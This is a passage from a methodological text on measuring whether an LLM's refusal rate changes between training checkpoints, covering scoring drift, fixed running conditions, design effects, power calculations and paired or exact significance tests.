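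A scoring error that changes with the model's style can create a false trend. Suppose the true refusal rate stays at 90%, but the model learns to decline more gently, and the scoring rule now misses 20% of refusals instead of 10%. The measured rate falls from 81.5% to 72.5%. This nine-point drop is almost as large as the one the ten-prompt probe produced, and it would appear even with thousands of prompts.

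Xu and colleagues ran into this kind of drift in the mathematics part of their study. Besides the two self-training methods, they trained Qwen3-8B on solutions from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b (distillation). They limited each response to 2,048 tokens. The share of responses cut off at this limit rose from 16.5% before training to 65.3% after one round of distillation, because the smaller model had learned the larger model's wordy style. The grader marked these responses wrong because they had no final answer.

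On that scoring, distillation was the most destructive method in the study, with 177 problems lost, or 1.10 for every problem gained. Yet among finished responses, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%. This rise is not a clean measure of improvement either, because finished responses may come disproportionately from easier problems. The auditors left distillation's count of lost problems out of their analysis of what the methods destroy. They kept the counts for STaR and majority-vote self-training, where between 12% and 17% of responses were unfinished.

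In a refusal probe, the 400-character limit can cause the same problem. If training makes the model restate the request and discuss it at length before declining, the refusal phrase may move past the limit, and the response will count as compliance. When a model writes out its reasoning, the response may also break off before the final answer begins. A phrase search on the final answer would then find nothing and record compliance, lowering the measured refusal rate, while a grader that looks for substantial help would record a refusal, raising it.

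Random grading errors add noise to every comparison because they move problems between right and wrong for no reason. Some mathematics graders take the last number in a response as the answer if they can't find a marked one. Xu and colleagues rejected this shortcut because it is close to a coin flip when a response is cut off. In one pilot run, it had supplied 78% of all the answers. A model-based grader also adds noise if it labels identical text differently from one run to the next.

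A few records are enough to catch most drift. For each checkpoint, a tester can log the average length of responses, the share that break off, and how far into the response the first refusal phrase appears. If any of these changes sharply, the refusal rate needs rechecking. The tester can also mix responses from the first and last checkpoints and label a sample by hand without knowing which checkpoint each came from. If the scoring rule agrees with the hand labels less often at one checkpoint than at the other, its errors have drifted. Testers should keep the full text of every response so they can apply a different rule later.

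### Keeping the running conditions fixed

Chat models are trained with special markers around the user's message, and leaving them out can change what the models refuse. Xie and colleagues found that without the markers, Llama 2 and Gemma models fulfilled 7 to 30 percentage points more of the harmful requests, while Llama 3 models barely changed. If a tester left out the markers at only one checkpoint, the result would look like a severe loss of safety. So the markers, any system instructions, the temperature and the length limit need to be the same at every checkpoint.

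A refusal rate from someone else's paper can't replace a measurement at checkpoint 0. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), a position paper, argues that inconsistent testing procedures introduce bias and noise, and that researchers must therefore reproduce earlier work under its exact set-up to compare results fairly.

Batching on the server is harder to control. To test its effect on refusals, Kadadekar gave three small models the same prompts at temperature 0 under different batch conditions. The automated scorer's labels differed between conditions for 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions, which suggested that batching was especially harmful to safety.

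The hand check behind the 0.16% rate in the previous section removed most of this effect. Only 17 of the 63 candidate safety changes were real changes in behaviour. The other 46, nearly three-quarters, were scoring errors, such as counting a change when a model refused both times in different words.

At a rate of 0.16%, batching would change about one response in every three runs of a 200-sample probe, far less than ordinary sampling noise. The true rate could be higher, because checking only the changed labels by hand misses cases where the behaviour changed but the label did not. A single reviewer also made all the judgements. When Kadadekar extended the test to 15 models, the safety prompts were no more likely to change than the ordinary ones. Rates for individual models ranged from zero to 2.39%, although he had not corrected these figures by hand. Models whose text varied more between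 batch conditions also had more refusal changes, with a correlation of 0.91, so a tester can compare raw outputs first to judge whether a model is likely to be affected.

To find the cause, he reran 55 of the prompts whose labels had changed. With the standard version of vLLM, a common program for running language models, 22 labels changed again. With a setting that makes the calculations independent of the batch, no labels or response texts changed. This is strong evidence about these prompts on one server set-up, but the three models had only one to three billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

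Kadadekar advises testing refusals on the exact set-up that will serve users, including the batch setting, and running ordinary questions alongside the harmful ones. If answers to both change equally often, the cause is probably general instability rather than a loss of safety. He also recommends checking quantisation (storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory) first, because related studies on the same set-up found that it had much larger effects than batching. A tester comparing checkpoints should therefore not compare a full-precision model at checkpoint 0 with a quantised one later.

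### Errors that survive repetition

Repeating a probe shows how much its result varies by chance, but it doesn't reveal errors in a scoring rule that every run shares. All three runs by Xu and colleagues used the same 400-character rule. If training had led the model to deflect politely in 5% of samples where it used to decline, all three would have shown a fall of about five points, apart from noise. If the model had instead learned to apologise and then comply, the runs could have shown no change even though it had become less safe. In either case, further runs would only narrow the range around the wrong value.

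## Working out how many prompts are needed

Once the prompts, scoring rule and running conditions are fixed, the remaining error is due to chance. A tester can estimate the size of this error before training starts and use it to calculate the smallest change the probe could detect. If the probe would miss changes large enough to matter, it needs more prompts before anyone runs it.

### Why 200 responses are worth about 100

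Two responses to the same prompt are usually more alike than responses to two different prompts. If a model has refused once to write a fraudulent letter, it will probably refuse again, so the second response adds little information about how the model handles harmful requests in general. Statisticians call this clustering, and in a refusal probe each prompt forms a cluster.

The loss depends on r, the correlation between two samples of the same prompt. If r is 0, they are no more alike than samples of different prompts. If r is 1, the model responds to a given prompt the same way every time, so every sample after the first is redundant.

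Suppose a single response has variance v and a tester averages m samples of one prompt. The variance of that average is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of size rv, divided by m²:

(mv + m(m − 1)rv) / m² = (v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

If the samples were independent, the variance of their mean would be v/m. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)r, is the design effect. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent responses.

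Xu and colleagues measured a design effect of 1.8 to 2.8 in their probe of 50 prompts with four samples each (m = 4). This puts r between about 0.27 and 0.6 and makes the 200 responses equivalent to about 70 to 110 independent ones. Taking more samples of the same prompts would only raise that number toward a limit, the number of prompts divided by r, which is between about 83 and 188 for 50 prompts.

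Design effects can be much larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors with and without clustering on several common tests, using Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test whose 9,622 questions share 588 passages, the standard error was 1.34 points with clustering and 0.44 without, a design effect of about 9. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard errors were 1.62 and 0.86 points, a design effect of about 3.5.

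Several wordings of one request in a refusal probe likewise form a single cluster. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals in real conversations, uses a similar grouping for a data source that does not identify users. It groups prompts with a similarity of at least 0.95 and treats each group as one cluster.

### More prompts or more samples

The design effect applies to the refusal rate at one checkpoint. Testers usually want the change in refusal rate between two checkpoints, and there is a separate formula for measuring that change on the same prompts.

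Training may change the refusal probability by different amounts on different prompts. Let T be the variance of these true changes across prompts. If the model refuses a prompt with probability p, a single response to that prompt has variance p(1 − p). Let W be the average of this variance across prompts.

On each prompt, the tester measures the true change plus two errors, one from the samples at each checkpoint. Each error has variance W/m, so the measured changes have variance T + 2W/m. Averaging over n independently chosen prompts divides this by n:

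variance of the refusal change = (T + 2W/m) / n.

Miller derives the same formula in different notation. The formula assumes the prompts are a random sample of all the requests the tester cares about. This is an approximation, because testers normally write or pick their prompts by hand.

Xu and colleagues do not report T or W, but plausible values can be worked out from their other figures. At a refusal rate of 0.87, the total variance of a response is 0.113. If r is 0.4, near the middle of the range above, 60% of this variance is within prompts, so W is 0.068. Their published intervals for the change in refusal rate imply standard errors of 3.2 to 4.1 percentage points. With this W, T would be between about 0.02 and 0.05.

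If T is 0.046, for example, the variance for 50 prompts with four samples each is (0.046 + 0.034)/50 = 0.0016, so the standard error is 0.040. The table compares this design with others.

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Responses per checkpoint | Standard error of the refusal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 16 | 800 | 3.3 points |
| 200 | 4 | 800 | 2.0 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.0 points |
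| 50 | unlimited | unlimited | 3.0 points |

Quadrupling the samples per prompt lowers the standard error from 4.0 points to 3.3, while quadrupling the number of prompts halves it with the same number of calls to the model. The last two rows show that 200 prompts sampled once each are as precise as 50 prompts sampled an unlimited number of times.

This is because more samples shrink only 2W/m, while more prompts shrink both terms. Xu and colleagues conclude the same about their own probe, writing that "prompts, not samples, are the unit that has to grow".

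A T of 0.046 is large for such light training. It would result if two or three of the 50 prompts switched between certain refusal and certain compliance, in both directions, while the rest stayed the same. Some of it may not come from training. If server conditions make the responses within one run resemble one another, as Broadwater warned, this formula counts the resemblance as part of T. More samples from the same run would not remove that error.

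### When extra samples help

The first few samples of each prompt are still useful. With the values above, the standard error of a 50-prompt probe falls from 6.0 points at one sample per prompt to 4.0 at four. Beyond that, most of the error comes from T, so more samples reduce it only slightly.

Extra samples are also as useful as extra prompts if the tester only wants to know whether the model changed on these particular 50 requests. Differences between prompts are then no longer a source of error, so T drops out of the formula. The standard error becomes √(2W/(mn)), or 2.6 points for 50 prompts with four samples each. Taking 16 samples per prompt lowers it to 1.3 points, and so does using 200 prompts with four samples each. The result applies only to the requests in the probe, so a company that wants to know whether training has weakened refusals in general has to use the larger standard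 error, which includes T.

The same holds for a frozen model. Its true change is zero on every prompt, so T is zero, and a tester can measure a probe's sampling noise by sampling the same prompts many times.

Another reason to take more samples is that good prompts are expensive to write and check. If a new prompt costs a, and one more sample of a prompt at both checkpoints costs b, the most precise probe for a given budget has

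m = √((2W/T) × (a/b))

samples per prompt. With the illustrative values, this is about 2 if the two costs are equal, 5 if a prompt costs ten times as much as a sample, and 17 if it costs a hundred times as much. A single sample per prompt is cheapest when prompts are free, but then the tester cannot separate W from T, so two is a sensible minimum.

A pilot run with several samples per prompt can be used to estimate both W and T. To estimate W, the tester calculates q(1 − q) × m/(m − 1) for each prompt, where q is the share of samples refused, and averages the results over all prompts and both checkpoints. With four samples, a unanimous prompt contributes 0, a three-to-one split contributes 0.25 and an even split contributes 0.33. For example, if 11 of 50 prompts split three to one, two split evenly and the rest are unanimous, W is 0.068. To estimate T, the tester calculates the variance of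 the 50 measured changes and subtracts 2W/m. If the result is negative, the tester can use zero, though a small pilot can easily underestimate T.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce W. In his example, a model's chance of answering correctly on a true-or-false test is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, which raises that variance to 1/4. This removes the noise within questions but triples the variance that resampling can't reduce. In a refusal probe, the same rounding exaggerates small shifts on single prompts, which raises T.

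### The smallest change a probe can detect

A tester can use the standard error to calculate the minimum detectable change, which is the smallest true change that the probe would detect with a chosen probability, conventionally 80%. That probability is the test's power for a change of that size.

Researchers in medicine and psychology have long used power calculations to plan experiments, but language researchers mostly ignored them until recently. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) illustrate why these calculations matter with two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A comparison with 100 people finds a significant difference more than 80% of the time, but one with 25 people does so only about 30% of the time.

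They then examined GLUE, a collection of language tests on which research groups competed for the best score. One of these tests, WNLI, has 147 questions. They estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing one on WNLI by 5.3 percentage points for the comparison to have 80% power. The papers that claimed a record on WNLI had improved on their baselines by an average of 1.7 points. Even SST-2, with 1,821 questions, could reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.0 point, while the average claimed improvement was 0.6. The tests would therefore be too small to support most further claims of progress.

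The calculation for a refusal probe takes two steps. A common test reports a change as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Suppose the true change has size d. The measured changes scatter around d, and 80% of them are larger than d minus 0.84 standard errors. For 80% of the results to be significant, this point must lie at the threshold:

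d − 0.84 × standard error = 1.96 × standard error,

so d is 2.8 standard errors. With a standard error of 4.0 points, the minimum detectable change is 11.2 points.

Xu and colleagues put the smallest change their 50-prompt probe can reliably detect at 9 to 12 points, which is 2.8 times the standard errors implied by their intervals. They also report a standard error of 4.4 to 5.7 points after allowing for clustering, which would raise the smallest detectable change to 12 to 16 points. The larger standard errors were probably calculated by treating the two checkpoints as separate groups of responses, and the intervals by comparing each prompt with itself, which cancels the stable differences between prompts that a model always refuses and prompts it often answers.

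The naive standard error of 3.2 to 3.5 points happens to be close to the 3.2 to 4.1 points underlying the intervals, because two mistakes nearly cancel. The naive calculation ignores clustering, which makes the estimate too small, and ignores that both checkpoints used the same prompts, which makes it too large. These mistakes might not cancel on another probe.

The minimum detectable change is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. The sizes below come from scaling the auditors' range by this rule and assume four samples per prompt.

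| Number of prompts | Smallest true change detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20 to 26 points |
| 50 | 9 to 12 points |
| 160 to 270 | 5 points |
| 1,000 to 1,700 | 2 points |
| 4,000 to 6,700 | 1 point |

The range in the first row is too low. With only ten prompts, the standard error is itself a rough estimate, so the usual test requires a larger result, which raises the range to about 23 to 29 points. If the tester sampled each of the ten prompts only once, the illustrative values of T and W give a minimum of about 38 points, even without that correction.

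Ten prompts with four samples each would detect a true ten-point fall less than 30% of the time. Fifty prompts would detect it between 68% and 88% of the time, depending on which of the auditors' intervals one uses. The auditors write that their 50-prompt probe "is being asked a question it cannot answer", since it can detect about 11 points and the suspected fall is about 10. But the 11-point figure assumes 80% power, which is only a convention, and a probe just below that level can still be useful. Fifty prompts would detect a five-point fall only about 24% of the time, at a standard error of 4.0 points.

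Public sets of harmful requests are large enough to detect medium-sized changes. If their prompts vary as much as the auditors' do, HEx-PHI's 330 instructions could detect a change of about 3.5 to 4.5 points, and SORRY-Bench's 440 could detect one of about 3 to 4 points, again with four samples per prompt.

The rows for small changes assume that T stays the same whatever the size of the average change. If training shifted the refusal probability by the same amount on every prompt, T would be zero, and about 110 prompts would be enough to detect a five-point change and about 670 to detect a two-point change. A tester who has no pilot data can calculate the number of prompts needed for several values of T and W and plan for the less favourable ones. Card and colleagues recommend trying a range of assumptions.

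They also describe a way to estimate power by simulation instead of formulas. For a refusal probe, the tester gives each imaginary prompt a refusal probability at checkpoint 0 and another at the later checkpoint, so that the average falls by, say, five points. A computer draws four responses per prompt at each checkpoint and runs the planned significance test on them. After thousands of repetitions, the share of runs with a significant fall is the estimated power. A simulation can include details that the formulas ignore, such as a few unstable prompts among many that the model always refuses, and it is more reliable than the formulas for small probes.

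Researchers should do these calculations before the experiment. Card and colleagues warn against using the change observed in a finished experiment to calculate its power, because that change includes the noise that the calculation is supposed to account for. A significant result also doesn't show that the probe had enough power, and an underpowered probe tends to overestimate the changes it detects, including changes between checkpoints.

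Miller does a similar calculation for general ability tests. With 198 questions and one answer per question, a test can reliably detect a difference between two models only if it is at least about 13.2 percentage points. Ten answers per question lower this to 7.5 points, but under the same assumptions even unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6. He calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions if there is no sampling noise, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. With his noise values and one answer per question, the same formula gives almost 3,900.

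### When the prompt is the wrong unit

Grouping responses by prompt is right for testing whether one model's refusal rate changed between two checkpoints, but broader claims may need larger clusters. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research and found that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for models reached through Anthropic's API as for the others.

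They calculated a 95% interval for this odds ratio in two ways. Grouping responses by prompt gives an interval of 14.6 to 30.3, and grouping them by model gives 5.7 to 77.6. On a logarithmic scale, where such intervals are symmetrical, the second is about 3.6 times as wide, so the variance is about 13 times as large.

The interval grouped by prompt shows only how the ratio might differ if the same 19 models received other prompts of the same kind. But the claim concerns a provider, and the study has only a few models from each one. On identical prompts, the models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, so a different selection of models could change the ratio a great deal. The wider interval would narrow with more models but hardly at all with more prompts. Both intervals lie well above 1, so the finding that refusals are more common through this provider still holds, but the size of the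 difference is very uncertain.

In another study, whether the result is statistically significant depends on how the responses are clustered. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) examines how models refuse political requests and reports an effect of 18.8 percentage points. The p-value, the probability of an effect at least this large arising by chance if none exists, is 0.037 when responses are clustered into 18 topics and 0.26 when they are clustered by the four models. The effect is therefore significant at the usual 0.05 threshold only when responses are clustered by topic.

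When a tester compares checkpoints, training runs can have the same role that models have in these studies. Suppose the refusal rate on a probe clearly falls after one run of majority-vote self-training. With enough prompts, the tester can conclude that this trained model refuses less than before. Showing that majority-vote self-training itself lowers refusals would take more runs, because a second run with a different random seed could turn out differently, and testing the first model on thousands of prompts would not reveal that.

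Xu and colleagues calculated how many mathematics problems majority-vote self-training lost for each one it gained. Resampling the problems from one run gave an interval of 0.46 to 0.79, which suggests that the method reliably gains more than it loses. But across three training seeds the ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.53, so in at least one run the method lost more problems than it gained. The single-run interval was therefore about three times too narrow to support any claim about the method. Their refusal probe reused the same stored checkpoints each time, so it cannot measure how much refusals vary between training runs.

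### Eleven prompts for an internal score

Some safety measurements work with very few prompts. In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use 11 harmful prompts to check whether a modified model still has the internal signs of refusal. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the original model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it starts to write. The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts gives a direction associated with refusal. A modified model scores high if its activations on harmful prompts still point in that direction.

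To see how much this score depends on the number of prompts, they built a pool of 200 harmful prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and drew random subsets 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the average score was 0.062 with one prompt and 0.018 with 11. They call 11 a practical compromise between stability and cost, but say the experiment doesn't show that it is the best number.

Whether a standard deviation of 0.018 is small depends on how far the score moves when refusals weaken. Huang and colleagues weakened the same model's refusals in twelve steps by removing the refusal direction from its weights. After two steps, the average score on harmful prompts had fallen from 0.283 to 0.184, a drop of 5.6 standard deviations, and the model fulfilled 19.1% of the 330 HEx-PHI requests, up from 10.6%.

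Counting refusals on 11 prompts would give a much weaker signal than the internal score. At a compliance rate of 10.6%, with one response per prompt, the standard deviation of the measured rate is about 9.3 points, which is larger than the 8.5-point rise. A refusal count would need over 400 prompts to match the signal-to-noise ratio of the internal score with 11.

The internal score has this advantage for two reasons. It is a continuous number, so it reflects even a slight weakening on each prompt, while a yes-or-no result stays the same until the model changes its response. It is also measured before the model writes anything, so no words are chosen at random and W is essentially zero. Neither reason applies to a refusal probe, so the number 11 does not carry over to it.

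The internal score also measures something different from behaviour. Two Llama variants in the study had almost the same score on harmful prompts, 0.064 and 0.074, but one fulfilled 94% of the HEx-PHI requests and the other 28%. More prompts would make the score more stable, but it still wouldn't show how often a model fulfils harmful requests.

The stability figure applies only to small sets drawn at random from the pool. On the original model, the 11 prompts that the researchers wrote for their main experiments average 0.283, while the pool of 200 averages 0.370. The gap is almost five times the standard deviation for random sets of 11. The researchers' prompts therefore do not behave like a random draw from the pool, and the hand-written prompts in a refusal probe may not either. Comparing checkpoints on the same prompts removes this difference only to the extent that training affects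 both kinds of prompt equally.

### Tools and cost

Testers no longer have to program these calculations themselves. Card and colleagues released notebooks for power analysis with their 2020 paper. *NLPStatTest* (2020), a toolkit for comparing language systems, also included power analysis, which the field rarely used, according to its paper. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a current option, a Python library that can calculate intervals that treat all samples of one prompt as a cluster. The library also has a separate function for planning the size of a test.

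The planning function needs care with a refusal probe because its standard formula compares two rates and assumes that every item is independent. To detect a fall from 87% to 82% with 80% power, the formula requires about 820 items per checkpoint. A tester who counts each response as an item would therefore plan 205 prompts with four samples each. The formula ignores both clustering and the use of the same prompts at each checkpoint, and the result is within the table's range of 160 to 270 only because these two errors offset each other. The same errors nearly cancelled in the auditors' naive standard errors. The library's simulation option can allow for correlation between the two sets of results on the same items, but Chandrahas describes no setting for repeated samples of one prompt. A tester can account for those with the variance formula or a short simulation.

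A larger probe is usually affordable. Xu and colleagues spent $2 on side tests, which covered three runs of the refusal probe and three of the general-knowledge quiz. Even if the refusal probe accounted for the full $2, three runs would cost about $11 with 270 prompts and about $68 with 1,700. A larger model or longer responses would cost more, but the main expense will probably be the work of finding several hundred harmful requests that really differ from one another.

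## Testing a change between checkpoints

After running the probe at two checkpoints, a tester must decide whether the difference between the two refusal rates is more than noise. Both rates come from the same prompts, with several responses sampled per prompt, so treating every response as a separate observation gives the wrong uncertainty. Reducing each prompt to one number before testing is simpler and safer.

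### One difference per prompt

For each prompt, the tester calculates the share of samples that are refusals at each checkpoint, then subtracts the share at checkpoint 0 from the share at the later checkpoint. If a model refused a prompt in all four samples before training and in three of four afterwards, the difference is −25 points. A probe of 50 prompts gives 50 differences, and their mean is the refusal change. Its standard error is

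standard deviation of the differences / √50.

The t-statistic is the mean divided by its standard error. With 50 prompts, the p-value is below 0.05 if t is above 2.01 or below -2.01.

Miller recommends paired differences like these whenever two models answer the same questions. Each prompt then contributes only one observation, so the test needs no correction for clustering among samples from the same prompt.

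Subtracting each prompt's refusal share at one checkpoint from its share at the other also cancels stable differences between prompts. If the two refusal rates have standard errors s₀ and s₁, and c is the correlation between the prompts' refusal shares at the two checkpoints, the standard error of the change is √(s₀² + s₁² − 2c·s₀·s₁). When s₀ and s₁ are equal and c is 0.5, this is 29% smaller than it would be without pairing.

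In one run of the general-knowledge quiz that Xu and colleagues gave alongside the refusal probe, the model trained with STaR gained 25 of the 200 questions and lost 11, a net improvement of 7 percentage points. McNemar's test pairs the results by question and uses only the 36 that changed. If training had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 0.029. Ignoring the pairing and treating the two scores as results on separate sets of questions would give a p-value of about 0.15.

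McNemar's test needs one answer per prompt at each checkpoint. If a probe takes four samples per prompt, the samples at checkpoint 0 can't be naturally paired with those at the later checkpoint, so the tester compares the averages instead.

### The 11.5-point drop under majority-vote self-training

The only significant refusal change in the audit is a measured drop of 11.5 points, or 23 fewer refusals out of 200, under majority-vote self-training. The 95% interval for the change is −19.6 to −3.4. The other two runs on the same checkpoints showed almost no change. The interval extends 8.1 points to each side, which divided by 1.96 gives a standard error of 4.1 points. This fits the t-statistic of −2.79 that Xu and colleagues report. With 50 prompts, the p-value is about 0.0075.

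The following invented pattern has the same mean and standard error as the published reading.

| Change in refusals out of four samples | Number of prompts |
|---|---|
| −4 | 1 |
| −3 | 2 |
| −2 | 5 |
| −1 | 11 |
| 0 | 25 |
| +1 | 4 |
| +2 | 2 |

In this pattern, half of the prompts do not change, and most of the others change by a single sample. The standard deviation of the differences is 29 points, so the standard error is 29/√50, or 4.1 points. The result does not depend on the one prompt that went from certain refusal to certain compliance, since without it the mean is −9.7 points and t is −2.57. A tester can repeat this check for every prompt, and should look closely at the responses to any prompt whose removal changes the conclusion.

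The audit contains three different sizes of standard error for a refusal change, and they lead to quite different p-values for this reading.

| Method | Standard error | t-statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat 200 responses as independent | 3.2 to 3.5 points | −3.6 to −3.3 | 0.0003 to 0.001 |
| Allow for clustering, as in the audit's text | 4.4 to 5.7 points | −2.6 to −2.0 | 0.012 to 0.049 |
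| Implied by the reading's published interval | 4.1 points | −2.8 | 0.0075 |

The naive method makes the evidence look roughly ten times stronger than the interval does. The clustered standard errors in the audit's text are larger than those behind its intervals, probably because only the intervals use pairing. If so, the formula above implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the prompts' refusal shares at the two checkpoints, which is plausible for a lightly trained model with only four samples per prompt. The released records include every response from this run, so anyone can check this by calculating both versions. The reading is significant either way, though only barely with the largest standard error.

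### Why ten prompts need an exact test

The paired t-test requires the mean of the differences to be roughly normally distributed, which ten prompts do not guarantee. Suppose a ten-prompt probe with four samples per prompt shows a ten-point drop because four prompts each lost one refusal and the other six stayed the same. The standard error is 4.1 points and t is −2.45. The p-value is 0.014 under a normal distribution and 0.037 under the t-distribution for ten prompts, and both would count as significant.

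A sign-flip test gives a different answer, with a p-value of 0.125. If the model has not changed, each prompt's difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign, because both sets of samples come from the same distribution. The test counts how many of the possible sign combinations give a mean at least as far from zero as the observed one. The four prompts that changed have 16 combinations, and only two are that extreme, all negative and all positive, so the p-value is 2/16.

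No other pattern of ten-point drop gives a lower p-value, so with ten prompts and four samples each, a ten-point drop can never be significant on this test. The smallest drop that can reach significance is 15 points, which requires six prompts to lose one refusal each while none gains any (p = 2/64 = 0.031).

With one sample per prompt, the sign-flip test is the same as the exact McNemar test. If five prompts change from refusal to compliance and none changes the other way, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. If six do, it is 0.031. The refusal rate must therefore fall by at least 60 points, such as from 87% to 27%, before the result is significant. A ten-point drop from one changed prompt has a p-value of 1.

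A tester who cares only about lost refusals could decide in advance to use a one-sided test, which counts only changes in that direction and halves these p-values. Five changed prompts would then be enough, but that is still a 50-point drop with one sample per prompt. If the tester chooses a one-sided test after seeing the direction of the result, the p-value will be half what it should be.

For the sign-flip test, the library described by Chandrahas tries every combination of signs when a probe has 12 items or fewer, and draws combinations at random when it has more. It uses the exact version of McNemar's test if fewer than 25 items changed. The sign-flip test is also a useful check on larger probes. For the invented 50-prompt pattern, it gives a p-value of 0.0095, close to the t-test's 0.0075.

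### Intervals that are too narrow

Small probes cause the same problem for confidence intervals. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often intervals contain the true value when they are based on the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation. They drew 100 true accuracies at random and simulated 200 sets of results for each, with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

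The approximation is worse when the refusal rate is near 100%. Suppose a model refuses 87% of the time and the tester samples ten prompts once each. The usual 95% interval then contains the true rate in only about 75% of readings. It fails mostly when the model refuses all ten prompts, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. Similarly, if no prompt's result changes between two checkpoints, the paired interval runs from 0 to 0, as if the change were known exactly. For a single refusal rate, Bowyer and colleagues suggest the Wilson interval, which is always wider than zero and contains the true rate about 97% of the time in the ten-prompt example.

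Their simulations of clustered questions and paired comparisons gave similar results, with intervals that were too narrow on small sets even when the formula allowed for the clustering or pairing. They recommend Bayesian intervals instead, which start from a prior, a distribution describing which values are plausible before the data arrive, and update it with the results. The Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage at every size, but the test favoured them because the simulated models were drawn from the same distributions used as priors. When the researchers changed the distribution of true accuracies, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the normal ones.

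Their method does not apply directly to a refusal probe. The paired version assumes each model answers each question once, and the clustered version covers only one model at a time, but a probe with four samples per prompt is both paired and clustered. A tester would have to combine the two versions or use the simpler corrections economists have developed for clustered data.

*When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* (MacKinnon, 2026) reviews these corrections. The number of clusters, here prompts, matters far more than the number of observations. Researchers once treated about 42 clusters as enough, but MacKinnon calls this a severe over-simplification because the clusters may also differ greatly from one another. One standard correction replaces the normal multiplier of 1.96 with one from a t-distribution, which is 2.26 for ten clusters and 2.01 for 50. This would widen the interval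 for the 11.5-point drop only slightly, to between −19.8 and −3.2 points.

Another correction is the jackknife, which recalculates the result with each cluster left out in turn and derives the standard error from how much the results vary. MacKinnon reports that it nearly always gives more reliable tests than the usual clustered formula. But in a probe with the same number of samples for every prompt, the two give exactly the same standard error for the mean difference, so the t-distribution is the only one of these corrections that has any effect.

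The jackknife matters when clusters are unequal. MacKinnon compares two datasets with 20 clusters, 19 of which have 500 observations each. If the last cluster has 10 observations, the tests may still be quite reliable, but if it has 10,000, every method is likely to fail because one cluster holds more than half of the data. A refusal probe would have the same problem if it contained 19 requests worded one way each and another worded 20 ways. Giving each request equal weight, however many wordings it has, would prevent this.

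All these methods assume that the clusters are independent. If training weakens refusals for a whole topic, such as fraud, the results for the five or six fraud prompts change together, which violates that assumption. The tester can then average the differences within each of the nine categories and test the nine averages, but nine clusters are few, and the multiplier rises to 2.31. MacKinnon describes the same trade-off: clusters that are too small make a test invalid, and clusters that are too large make it unreliable. No method is reliable in every case, so he advises calculating several and simulating how they perform on data like the researcher's own.

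### Testing a trend over all checkpoints

Comparing the last checkpoint with checkpoint 0 ignores the readings in between. A tester who wants to use them can choose a formula before training that turns each prompt's readings into one number, and then test the mean of those numbers as before. For checkpoints 0 to 3, let q₀ to q₃ be the shares of samples refused. The slope of the straight line that best fits one prompt's four readings is

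(3q₃ + q₂ − q₁ − 3q₀) / 10.

If a prompt's refusal share is 100%, 75%, 75% and 50% at four successive checkpoints, its slope is −15 points per checkpoint, or −45 points over the whole run.

Which formula is most sensitive depends on how refusals change. The table shows the ratio of the expected result to its sampling noise for three formulas, scaled so that the ratio is 100 for the comparison of the last checkpoint with checkpoint 0.

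| Formula | Steady decline | Drop in the first round that then persists |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint minus checkpoint 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Slope over all four checkpoints | 105 | 95 |
| Average of the three later checkpoints minus checkpoint 0 | 82 | 122 |

With four checkpoints, the slope is only 5% more sensitive to a steady decline than the simple comparison, but this advantage grows with the number of checkpoints. With 20, about as many as Shao and colleagues used for their HarmBench curves, the slope roughly halves the sampling noise in the estimated total change. Using the slope does not reduce the error from real differences in how prompts respond to training. Trying all three formulas and reporting the most striking result is equivalent to running three tests.

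A logistic model is an alternative that works with the individual responses. It describes the log-odds of refusal (the logarithm of the odds) for prompt i at checkpoint t as

(α + aᵢ) + (β + bᵢ) × t.

Here α is the typical starting level and β is the typical change per checkpoint. The term aᵢ lets each prompt start at its own level, and bᵢ lets each prompt change at its own rate. The test checks whether β differs from zero.

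Many analyses include aᵢ but leave out bᵢ, so they assume that training affects every prompt equally. If it does not, the standard error is too small. With the illustrative values from the section on sizing, the standard error for a comparison of two checkpoints is 4.0 points, but sampling noise alone would give 2.6. If some prompts move up and others down but the average change is zero, a test that uses 2.6 would report a significant change about 20% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

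Fitting the model takes more data than averaging the slopes. With 50 prompts and four samples each, software may estimate the variation in bᵢ as zero, which causes the same error as leaving that variation out. The coefficient β is hard to convert into percentage points because the same shift in the odds changes the refusal probability far more on borderline prompts. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024) study jackknife and bootstrap methods for models with yes-or-no outcomes, including logistic models, in *Cluster-Robust Jackknife and Bootstrap Inference for Binary Response Models*. For a small probe, testing the average slope is usually better because it lets each prompt change at its own rate without estimating how much those rates vary.

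### Allowing for several tests

The 11.5-point drop is one of six refusal changes measured with the 50-prompt probe, one for each combination of two training methods and three runs. If nothing had changed, the probability of at least one significant result in six independent tests at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A single significant result among six is therefore not surprising in itself.

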